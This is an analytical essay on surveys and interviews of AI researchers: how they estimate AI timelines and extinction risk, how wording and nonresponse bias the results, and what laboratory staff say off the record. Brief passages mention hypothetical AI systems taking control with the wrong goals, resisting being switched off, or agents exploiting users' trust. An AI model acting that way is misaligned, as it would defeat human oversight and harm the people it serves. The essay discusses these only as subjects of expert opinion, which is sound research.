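The UCL researchers overreach when they conclude from respondents' wide range of worries that the people closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, the pattern Donald MacKenzie found among missile engineers. A hundred people who were each quite sure about a different danger would produce the same range.

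### Do company researchers answer differently?

If employers' interests strongly shaped beliefs, researchers in firms should differ most from researchers in universities on questions where their employers have money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked whether AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text and images. Only a quarter of all respondents said yes. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of people in industry chose the strictest option, which would require explicit permission from whoever created the material.

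A gap of four percentage points is small, given what such a rule would cost the companies. This makes it unlikely that working for a company is enough to sway people's views on training data. But "industry" covers far more than the few firms that train large models, and an engineer who uses AI to inspect bridges has no obvious stake in copyright, so the comparison isn't evidence about the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

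People in firms were more likely than researchers in universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. However, they were more likely to worry about hype (7 percent against 4) and jobs (9 against 7), which one wouldn't expect from people protecting their employers' image. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted answers into 51 categories and looked for differences along five variables. Running every comparison at their threshold of significance would turn up about 13 differences by chance, so the gaps on hype and the environment, which pass a much stricter test, deserve more trust than the gap on jobs.

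Researchers seem less protective of their field on regulation than one might expect. Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Nearly all thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and a majority said the technology industry has too much say over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did. Respondents could give all of these answers without accepting a rule that would slow their own work.

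More recently, almost 40 percent of 103 researchers told the news site Cybernews that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This is not good evidence of a rise from the 35 percent who preferred slower progress in 2023, because the question was different and the margin of error with 103 people is more than nine points either way, even if the sample is random.

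The UCL survey is also relevant to a common justification for building dangerous technology, that somebody else will build it anyway. In the survey, 51 percent of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing that AGI is coming regardless may make haste seem sensible, or people who enjoy the work and want to get on with it may find it comforting to believe that AGI is inevitable. Someone would have to survey the same people repeatedly to see which opinion came first.

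### How wording moves the date

In AI Impacts' surveys, Grace and colleagues asked researchers in several ways when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers differed by decades depending on the question.

One difference came from whether the survey team asked respondents for years or for probabilities. The team randomly split respondents in half. One half received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach each one. The other half received three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and estimated how likely success would be by then. In both cases, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to find when the group as a whole expected a 50 percent chance of success.

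Both questions ask for the same curve. Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 17 years should give a probability a little above 50 percent for 20 years. Yet the half who supplied years reached an even chance after 17 years, while the half who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. Only the first group's answers implied that success within 20 years was more likely than not. Chance decided who received which version, so the two groups had the same opinions, employers and temperaments on average, and the difference in their answers came from the wording.

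A bigger gap appeared between two descriptions of what the machines would do, with respondents in 2023 placing "full automation of labor" 69 years after "high-level machine intelligence." High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude jobs such as jury service where being human matters in itself. Because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

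| What Grace and colleagues asked for in 2023 | Time until an even chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents supply years | 17 years |
| All tasks, respondents supply probabilities | 34 years |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 years (2047) |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 years (2116) |
| Human level in the respondent's own area, projected from progress so far | 19 years |

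The questions about tasks and occupations differed in more than framing, so the gap between their answers is not quite a pure framing effect. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may well have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, which has exceeded sixty years in every survey where they asked both questions.

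It matters which of these numbers reaches the public. In 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* led with a forecast of 37 years and said in the same sentence that it left out the answers about occupations, which had been "strikingly later" in 2016. The later paper puts both dates in its abstract, but a campaigner can still quote only 2047 to hurry Congress, or only 2116 to calm it down, without misreporting the survey.

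The obvious explanation is that many researchers have no date in mind until somebody asks. They put one together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, much as the shoppers in the stockings experiment put together reasons. Two other findings support this explanation. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, and 206 gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely to have happened as more time passed, which is impossible.

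The same may be true of p(doom). Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, caused either by AI advances in general, by AI advances within the next 100 years, or by human inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI advances in general. But 51 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so the four-point gap could be due to chance, but the more specific question should have produced a clearly lower figure.

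A survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, found a far more extreme effect among American college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In its reply to critics, AI Impacts doubts that this affects AI researchers much. It argues that somebody whose real guess was one in a million, but who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, though one would expect them to have already come across rare events and lowered their estimates.

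That is a good answer to the charge that people with a tiny number in mind are rounding it up. It is less convincing if they have no number in mind, because someone who thinks "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" could feel equally honest answering 5 percent or one in ten thousand.

These wording effects don't suggest that respondents are insincere. Someone who wanted to hide their opinion, or to make AI sound imminent to raise the value of their shares, would presumably try to give the same impression whichever version of the question they got. The answers are also still informative. Both halves of the 2023 sample expected machines to do all tasks sooner than the whole 2022 sample had, so the shift towards earlier dates appears under either wording, even though the dates themselves differ. Comparing groups or years in which people answered identical questions is therefore much more useful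 than relying on any single figure.

The reason a researcher gives for an estimate may not be what produced it. Suppose she puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, explains that she is worried about deceptive AI, and drops to 7 percent after reading a good rebuttal. A change in the question's wording might have moved her estimate just as far. And if she made up the number when asked, she may have come up with the reason then too.

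### The people who don't reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from the point of view of people already preoccupied with doom. If enough researchers declined for the same reason, the respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole, and the median of 5 percent will overstate the field's concern.

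Of the people contacted, 15 percent responded, and 58 percent of those respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. If the other 85 percent would all have given a lower figure, the share among everyone contacted is about 9 percent. If they would all have given at least 5 percent, it is about 94 percent. The responses alone therefore can't rule out a large nonresponse bias, and any narrower range depends on assumptions about how the others would have answered.

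AI Impacts has worked harder than most to make those assumptions plausible. Its invitation didn't mention risk. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who started answering, 95 percent finished. AI Impacts calculates that even if the 5 percent who didn't finish were the least worried, the medians would still be 5 percent.

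It also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate makes the field look slightly less worried than it is.

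The most persuasive check uses only respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, because they are unlikely to have taken a survey to sound the alarm. AI Impacts found that their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5 percent, so committed worriers didn't produce the result. But while these estimates show what AI researchers say when asked, they are not much evidence about extinction, because the people who gave them had hardly thought about it.

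The check is also weak evidence about refusals like Dietterich's, because people who find the whole subject silly may be missing at every level of prior thought, including the lowest. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. One objection was that the survey would help campaigns to slow AI down, and another was that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve responses are too few to show how common such motives are.

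The median for everyone contacted would drop below 5 percent if fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have given at least 5 percent, compared with 58 percent of respondents. A gap of nine or ten points is plausible. The claim that a sizeable minority of researchers see a serious danger depends much less on who responded. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give extremely bad outcomes a 10 percent chance, the share for everyone contacted would fall from 38 to about 22 percent, which is still thousands of researchers.

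The UCL survey is more exposed to the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished. The researchers analysed the answers of 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited, and AI Impacts uses this lower rate when it compares the two surveys. AI Impacts also criticises the UCL paper for reporting no effort to reduce or measure the bias. O'Donovan and colleagues do acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. An invitation to discuss responsibility and public engagement attracts a particular kind of respondent, but nobody knows in which direction this tilts the results.

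Critics have also asked whether AI Impacts wants alarming answers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 survey, both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while quietly trying to introduce it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberate distortion, but motivated reasoning can be unintentional. It is more reassuring that she and her colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can check their work. The UCL team is open to the same suspicion, because it began with the view that a few powerful voices exaggerate AI's promises and threats, and then reported that researchers are more "normal" than the debate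 suggests.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

A survey can get closer to why people believe what they do by asking them about their colleagues. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and others, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their own opinion on a list of controversies, then predicted what share of the other respondents would agree.

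Respondents were often badly wrong about what their colleagues believed. They predicted that 47 percent would agree that making existing methods bigger could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. The people who held this view were evidently vocal enough to seem more numerous than they were. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues valued linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines.

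This is a problem for anyone who forms opinions by deferring to others. A young researcher who trusts the field's judgment more than her own might have become keener on scaling because she thought nearly half of her colleagues believed in it, when only 17 percent did. The finding also shows how a whole field can drift towards a view without anyone hearing a new argument for it. It doesn't show that the 17 percent were wrong, and language models have since become much more capable, largely by growing.

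Michael and colleagues also asked about catastrophe, and Grace and colleagues report that 36 percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so the respondents may not be representative. But it is harder to attribute the gap between opinions and predictions to who replied, unless people who take surveys differ unusually from their colleagues.

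Researchers may also misjudge each other on AI risk. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research, yet around half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad. Some respondents may have been thinking of the public's fears and not their colleagues'. Even so, many researchers seem to hold a worry that they would attribute to ignorance in someone else, rather like the biochemists whom Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed. A survey could settle the matter by asking respondents to predict the median answer to the extinction question.

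In October 2022, Sam Clarke invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people debate AI risk, to name the people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. He published the results, from 91 people, as *Deference on AI timelines* in 2023. Anyone who saw the invitation could reply, so the sample comes from a small and unusually interested community. The survey is still one of the few attempts to find out where opinions on timelines come from.

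A simple calculation shows why such a survey is useful. Suppose 100 people each copy their timelines from one of three experts, with 50 following the first, 30 the second and 20 the third. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, the average of all 100 answers is only as reliable as the average of *n* independent opinions, where *n* is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here that is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 2.6. If the experts read one another and their errors become more alike as a result, the number is lower.

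Clarke's method relies on people knowing whom they defer to, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. A stronger test would be to track people's estimates over time and check whether they follow those of often-cited forecasters.

Newer surveys have some of the features needed for this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and usually see a summary of everyone's answers before revising their own. The 272 participants rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, where catastrophic could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Because financial losses alone could count as catastrophic, the figures can't be compared with anyone's p(doom). The rounds are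 still useful, because an expert who moves towards the group after seeing only its average has deferred to it, while one who moves after reading another expert's comment may have learned something.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In an early survey, it asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share and the probability can differ widely. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, but who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 percent.

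Severin Field combined a survey with passages for experts to read, and Anthropic surveys its own staff about what they expect from Claude.

### Getting an honest answer to an awkward question

If researchers misstate their views in public, their anonymous answers should differ from their signed ones, but the available comparisons are too crude to show whether they do. In filmed interviews published by Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly half, according to SMARTmania, and Neel Nanda said at least 10 percent. Both figures are at or above the anonymous median of 10 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and people who expect no catastrophe have little reason to appear in such a film. A proper test would survey a single group of researchers and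 tell a randomly chosen half that their names would appear beside their answers.

AI Impacts promised to anonymise its survey results, but it sent every participant a private link and paid many of them, so respondents had to trust it to keep their names separate from their answers. That promise is probably enough for a tenured professor. But an employee of a frontier laboratory who thinks her company should stop its next training run might not risk saying so, especially in a survey the company itself conducts.

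Statisticians have methods that protect people even from the survey's organisers. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, chance contaminates each answer. Suppose a laboratory's staff have to say yes or no to "My employer should stop training more capable models for now". Everyone privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one say yes whatever they think, those who roll a six say no, and the rest tell the truth. If π is the share who really agree, the expected share of yes answers is

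λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π

and the analyst can turn this round to get π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (2/3). If 30 percent say yes, the estimate is that 20 percent agree. No individual yes proves much, since only about 56 percent of the people who gave one would actually hold the view. Asking another random group the question outright would then show how many people hide their opinion when there is no die.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 employees, the margin of error in this example is nearly seven percentage points either way, compared with about four for a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

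A list experiment is easier to explain to participants but needs far more of them. Members of one random group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Members of another see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the difference implies that about 25 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed which statements they chose. However, people's totals vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement. If they typically differ from the average by about one statement, a margin of error of five percentage points requires roughly 6,000 participants. That is more than either AI Impacts or UCL has ever recruited, and no laboratory could find that many in one research team.

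These techniques seem to work where their estimates can be checked. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) used them to ask people in Mississippi how they had voted on an anti-abortion measure, and compared the estimates with the official count. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against it. List experiments came closer, and randomised response came closest.

Surveys can also reward honest answers. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. They told some that a donation to charity would grow with the truthfulness of their answers. In that group, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others, although all responses were anonymous.

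Nobody can check such answers individually, so the scoring relies on people's predictions about their colleagues. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who holds an opinion tends to think it more widespread than other people do, so she can expect the group to underestimate it, and her best chance of a high score is to admit to it. The method requires each respondent to give an opinion and a guess about everyone else's. Michael and colleagues collected both in 2022, and AI Impacts already pays its respondents.

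## Interviews and fieldwork with researchers and laboratory staff

An interviewer can ask a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent how she reached that figure, what would change her mind and what her colleagues think, whereas a survey may record only the figure. But interviews reach far fewer people, and someone has to interpret the answers.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews were about recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Seven participants worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The other five came from large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits. Each interview lasted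 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewers promised anonymity.

Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants argued that it would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 they feared that it would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, most often because of limits on computing power.

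That is far more concern than the University College London survey found when it asked thousands of researchers for their biggest worry, but the two studies asked different questions of different people. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through participants' recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. The researchers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which probably widened the range of views. But the sample still consists largely of people who already found the subject worth discussing, so it can't show how worried the whole field is.

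### What participants wanted governments to do

The interviewers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. A forecaster at a nonprofit said the more precisely you define a red line, the less it has to do with the danger you're worried about. A laboratory researcher thought checking compliance would be a nightmare. Another expected any threshold chosen now to look silly later, and warned that it might block useful progress.

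Many of the doubters preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how much of a company's AI research is automated. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures. In the main text, they count five who clearly preferred transparency to red lines, often without being asked directly. Both may be true, since a person can want reporting rules and red lines, but five is the only figure they give.

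An employee whose company plans to automate its own research has an obvious reason to prefer reporting over a ban, and the interviews can't rule out that this influenced laboratory staff. However, people who don't work for a laboratory can reach a similar position. The two participants from nonprofits raised similar practical objections to red lines, and one of them wanted mandatory monitoring instead.

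The figures are also less reliable than they look because of how the researchers sorted the answers. Field alone devised the categories after reading the transcripts, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed with him. For the charts of participants' positions, the researchers had Claude classify the transcripts one at a time. The example instructions they published included the kind of organisation each participant belonged to. This matters because the study's most interesting finding is a difference between kinds of organisation. A person who expects laboratory staff to be confident may classify a vague answer as a confident one, and a language model may show the same bias. Removing the affiliations and having two people classify every transcript would have been an easy safeguard.

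Another result depends heavily on how answers are counted. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use. In the main text, they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep such systems internal, and that six gave more qualified answers.

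### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path from existing systems to automated AI research. Seventeen participants described a similar progression. As one summed it up, models become very good at programming, and a model that can program very well can nearly do AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. A doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But a professor saw nothing to stop machines from doing a doctoral student's work.

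With so few people, some of this may be chance. Suppose, to use invented figures, that six of the seven laboratory researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.

The participants had several explanations for the divide:

- **First-hand experience.** A former laboratory researcher said that people inside had watched the pace of progress for years, and had seen one argument after another for why it would stop turn out to be false.
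- **Encouragement from managers.** Two current laboratory researchers said that their leaders brought up the dangers of self-improving AI themselves and wanted staff to think about them.
- **Fear of ridicule or lost funding.** A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One of the laboratory researchers thought that they also worried about their grants.
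- **Pressure from investors.** Sceptical participants pointed out that laboratories answer to investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.
- **Selection.** Laboratory staff said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them.

These answers partly fit the pattern that Gilbert and Mulkay found among biochemists, who attributed their own views to evidence and their opponents' views to psychology. The former laboratory researcher credited experience, while the sceptics blamed investors. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating research also fits the pattern, because he was explaining his colleagues' views and not his own when he called scepticism a cultural habit of academia, where people who don't criticise appear ignorant. The laboratory staff who mentioned selection are more persuasive, since their explanation of their own side doesn't flatter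 it.

The study can't distinguish between these five explanations, because each would produce the same split. The views of the four former laboratory researchers might have helped. If seeing rapid progress had convinced them, they should still be convinced after leaving, whereas a belief that depended on managers or shares might fade. But their views were mixed, and four people are too few to tell whether some lost confidence after leaving or left because they already had doubts.

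Field's interviews were anonymous, so an academic who expected an intelligence explosion but kept quiet only to avoid mockery could have safely said so. Many academics were still sceptical, which is weak evidence that their scepticism was not only a way to avoid ridicule. Fear of mockery may still matter by keeping people from thinking about the subject at all. One doctoral student believed that most AI researchers never think about it.

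Comparing countries might also help. A professor from China said that people there generally consider an intelligence explosion impossible or far off, and that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and making money. If he is right, working for an AI company is not enough to produce the belief that one is near, and something particular to Silicon Valley must contribute. So far the evidence is his account and those of a few others who know Chinese research.

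Learning more would require interviewing the same people before and after they join a laboratory. In a hypothetical study, a university asks its new AI doctoral students how likely it is that machines will do most AI research by 2035. The students who later join laboratories give an average of 50 percent, and those who stay in universities give 30. Two years after the first group leaves, the averages are 65 and 35. The gap has grown from 20 points to 30. The first 20 points came from selection, because they existed before anyone changed jobs. The other 10 could come from experience, managers, money or new friends. Separating these causes requires comparing recruits with one another as well as with the people who stayed.

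| Explanation | What following the same people should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection | Future recruits differ from their classmates before they apply, and change little after they join |
| First-hand experience | Recruits who see unreleased results change more than recruits who don't, and outsiders catch up once the results are public |
| Encouragement from managers | People who move to another team drift towards the new manager's view without seeing new results |
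| Ridicule or lost funding | Academics take the idea more seriously after they get tenure or leave |
| Investor pressure | Staff express more confidence in public than in private, especially when the company is raising money |

Field and colleagues already have useful data for such a follow-up. They often asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and such evidence or milestones came up in 22 interviews. The answers can identify a person's crux, a question whose answer the person says would change their view of the larger issue. One professor's milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. The doctoral student who doubted that machines could have transformative ideas wanted to see a system propose a new way of refining a trained model and show that it works at large scale. The student expected something like this within a year or two. Several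 people mentioned the length of task that AI systems can complete alone, and one was waiting for tasks that take a person 40 hours.

Because these answers date from 2025, an interviewer could return to each person after the milestone has passed. If someone who named it as a crux has changed their mind, the stated reason was probably real. If they instead say the milestone never mattered and name a harder one, they may have been rationalising, although they may also have learned that the original test was easier than it looked.

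### What researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who used to work in the technology industry, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she had talked off the record with researchers from frontier laboratories for about an hour each. Some were friends, others acquaintances or strangers. She asked them many questions about AI, including what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old with B grades. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea how to answer that question. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to take over many jobs within a few years.

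Sun then asked why they were building it. The more common answer was that AI would bring enormous benefits, such as an end to disease, very cheap goods and freedom from unpleasant work. Others thought that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, because Anthropic's competitors would carry on if it stopped. This led them to say that they could at least make the technology safer by being involved, and that they might as well secure a share of the wealth.

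Each of these reasons implies something that would make the person reconsider:

- Someone who builds AI for its benefits should waver if the cures seem unlikely to arrive.
- Someone who thinks it inevitable should waver if all the leading companies agree to stop.
- Someone who says "better us than them" should waver if their own company turns out to be no more careful than the one that would take its place. If people at every laboratory say this, some of them must be wrong.
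- Someone who wants a financial stake should waver once they have enough money.

The researchers in Sun's study often gave several reasons together, and someone with several reasons can stop believing one and still keep the job. Interviews can show which reasons people find acceptable to give, but not which reason actually motivates them, and even a sincere speaker may not know that.

People don't usually like to admit that they work for money when they also think their work might be dangerous. Sun's contacts often talked about escaping the "permanent underclass", the idea that once machines can do every job, people without capital will have no way to improve their position. She says this is largely an edgy joke that few people believe literally, but she also thinks such jokes let people express things that are hard to say. In C. Wright Mills's terms, the joke may make an awkward motive acceptable,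 because taking a high salary then sounds prudent rather than greedy.

Sun takes the joke seriously because she thinks it influences what people do. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI laboratories, and had chosen their dissertation topics accordingly. This is a second-hand report about one cohort, and high salaries might have attracted the same students without any theory about an underclass. Still, it suggests that a study of selection could start with doctoral cohorts, whose members are easy to find before they leave.

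A few influential people told Sun that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One said at a conference workshop that he worried less about what would happen to people than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still running things. Sun stresses that this is a minority view. Few people would probably express it on a survey their employer could read, which is a good reason to talk to them off the record.

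In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Truex asked Sun whether people in the industry are sincere. She thinks they mostly are, and that many are more worried than they can say. People at laboratories and investment firms have urged her to write about job losses because their employers restrict what they can say themselves. If this is common, people at these companies are more worried in private than in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their warnings were marketing.

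Her argument about the companies' leaders is less convincing. According to Sun, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have softened their language about job losses as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. She infers that their earlier warnings were sincere, because the two men toned them down when they most needed investors to like them. But she also told 80,000 Hours that for years the companies were mainly trying to impress investors and recruit researchers, and that an executive might pretend to care about safety because good researchers do. So the change of tone doesn't show whether the warnings were sincere. An executive who told each audience what it wanted to hear would also have warned of upheaval when recruiting people who believed in it, and offered reassurance when trying to win over the public.

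Sun also points out that people can be sincere and still mistaken. Many in the industry have only ever worked in software, where training data is plentiful, most of the information needed is on the computer, and it is easy to check whether a program runs. She thinks they overestimate how readily AI will take over jobs that lack these features. On her account, their predictions about nurses or salespeople come partly from watching AI do their own jobs, whatever argument they give. This objection is much weaker against the prediction Field's participants made, because AI research is largely programming.

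In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun (2026) says she conducted more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for her New York Times essay on the underclass. Her sample is informal and includes friends. Her interviewees spoke on condition that she not identify them, so nobody can check most of what she reports. Her account is good evidence that people in laboratories give these justifications, but not of how common they are.

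### When the interview changes the answer

An earlier project had a much better sample. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and published the results as *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Eighty-three agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so readers can check the conclusions against what they said.

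About three quarters said at some point that highly general AI would eventually arrive. Thirty people said it never would, but nine of them also estimated when it would, in the same conversation. These nine may have been persuaded, since Gates introduced the question by describing a decade of rapid progress. Or they may not have had a settled opinion, like many of the survey respondents whose forecasts depended on the wording.

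When Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people may not know what changed their minds. Still, if an hour's conversation can change what half the participants think, an interviewer who asks for someone's reasons may be helping to create those reasons. For example, a researcher who had never considered whether machines might resist being switched off could leave the interview with a view on it and a fluent argument for that view.

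The interviews also weakly suggest that people in companies and universities already differed on timelines before the current boom. Groups of participants who expected general AI later tended to include a larger share of academics, but the pattern was noisy and did not hold for those who thought general AI would never come. It is also weak evidence about frontier laboratories, since industry includes many other companies.

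People who specialise in AI safety may be no better at knowing where their opinions come from. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others, which is sensible but only works if people can tell which of their views come from their own understanding. Seven broadly accepted the familiar account in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential organisation concerned about this risk.

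Some of these specialists criticised their own movement for being insular and having too little independent thought. One of them, Daniel Filan, suggested that expectations follow whatever has recently impressed people. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was the most prominent success, many expected general AI to resemble it. After language models took over, people expected general AI to come from those. Someone in either period could have given a detailed technical argument for their view, but the latest success might have convinced them instead.

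### How a company can act against its employees' views

Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on making advanced AI do what its designers intend. Thirteen showed some interest. The others often said that the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other skills and priorities. Many researchers assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with it.

Product teams divide responsibility in a similar way. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks for people. Each developer ranked five risks they had already marked as relevant to their own product and explained the order. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its job badly, 13 prioritized risks that would put users off, and 11 prioritized risks that could lead to breaches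 of regulations. Nine considered whether a risk mattered to clients or to current business goals. One postponed dealing with the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it belonged much later on the product's road map.

These developers gave commercial reasons without embarrassment, unlike people explaining why they build something that might end civilisation. In a product team, clients' worries are a respectable reason to fix a problem. The developers also tended to rank a risk higher when they didn't know how to reduce it, which suggests they weren't simply choosing the easy work or looking for an excuse to do nothing. But ranking a risk highly didn't mean they had solved it. Twenty-two said that safeguards added to the engineering work, 12 that they made the agent perform worse, and nine that there wasn't enough time.

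Fifteen of the 35 placed some of the responsibility elsewhere. One, who called himself "the tech guy", said he could make the agent as consistent as possible, but anything beyond that was up to the organisation. Another found a security flaw in a different team's tool, but that team had other priorities, so he had to work around the flaw. Lee and colleagues suggest that the process of building a product gave people few occasions to raise harms that no single product was responsible for, such as job losses. They don't conclude that developers were unaware of these harms.

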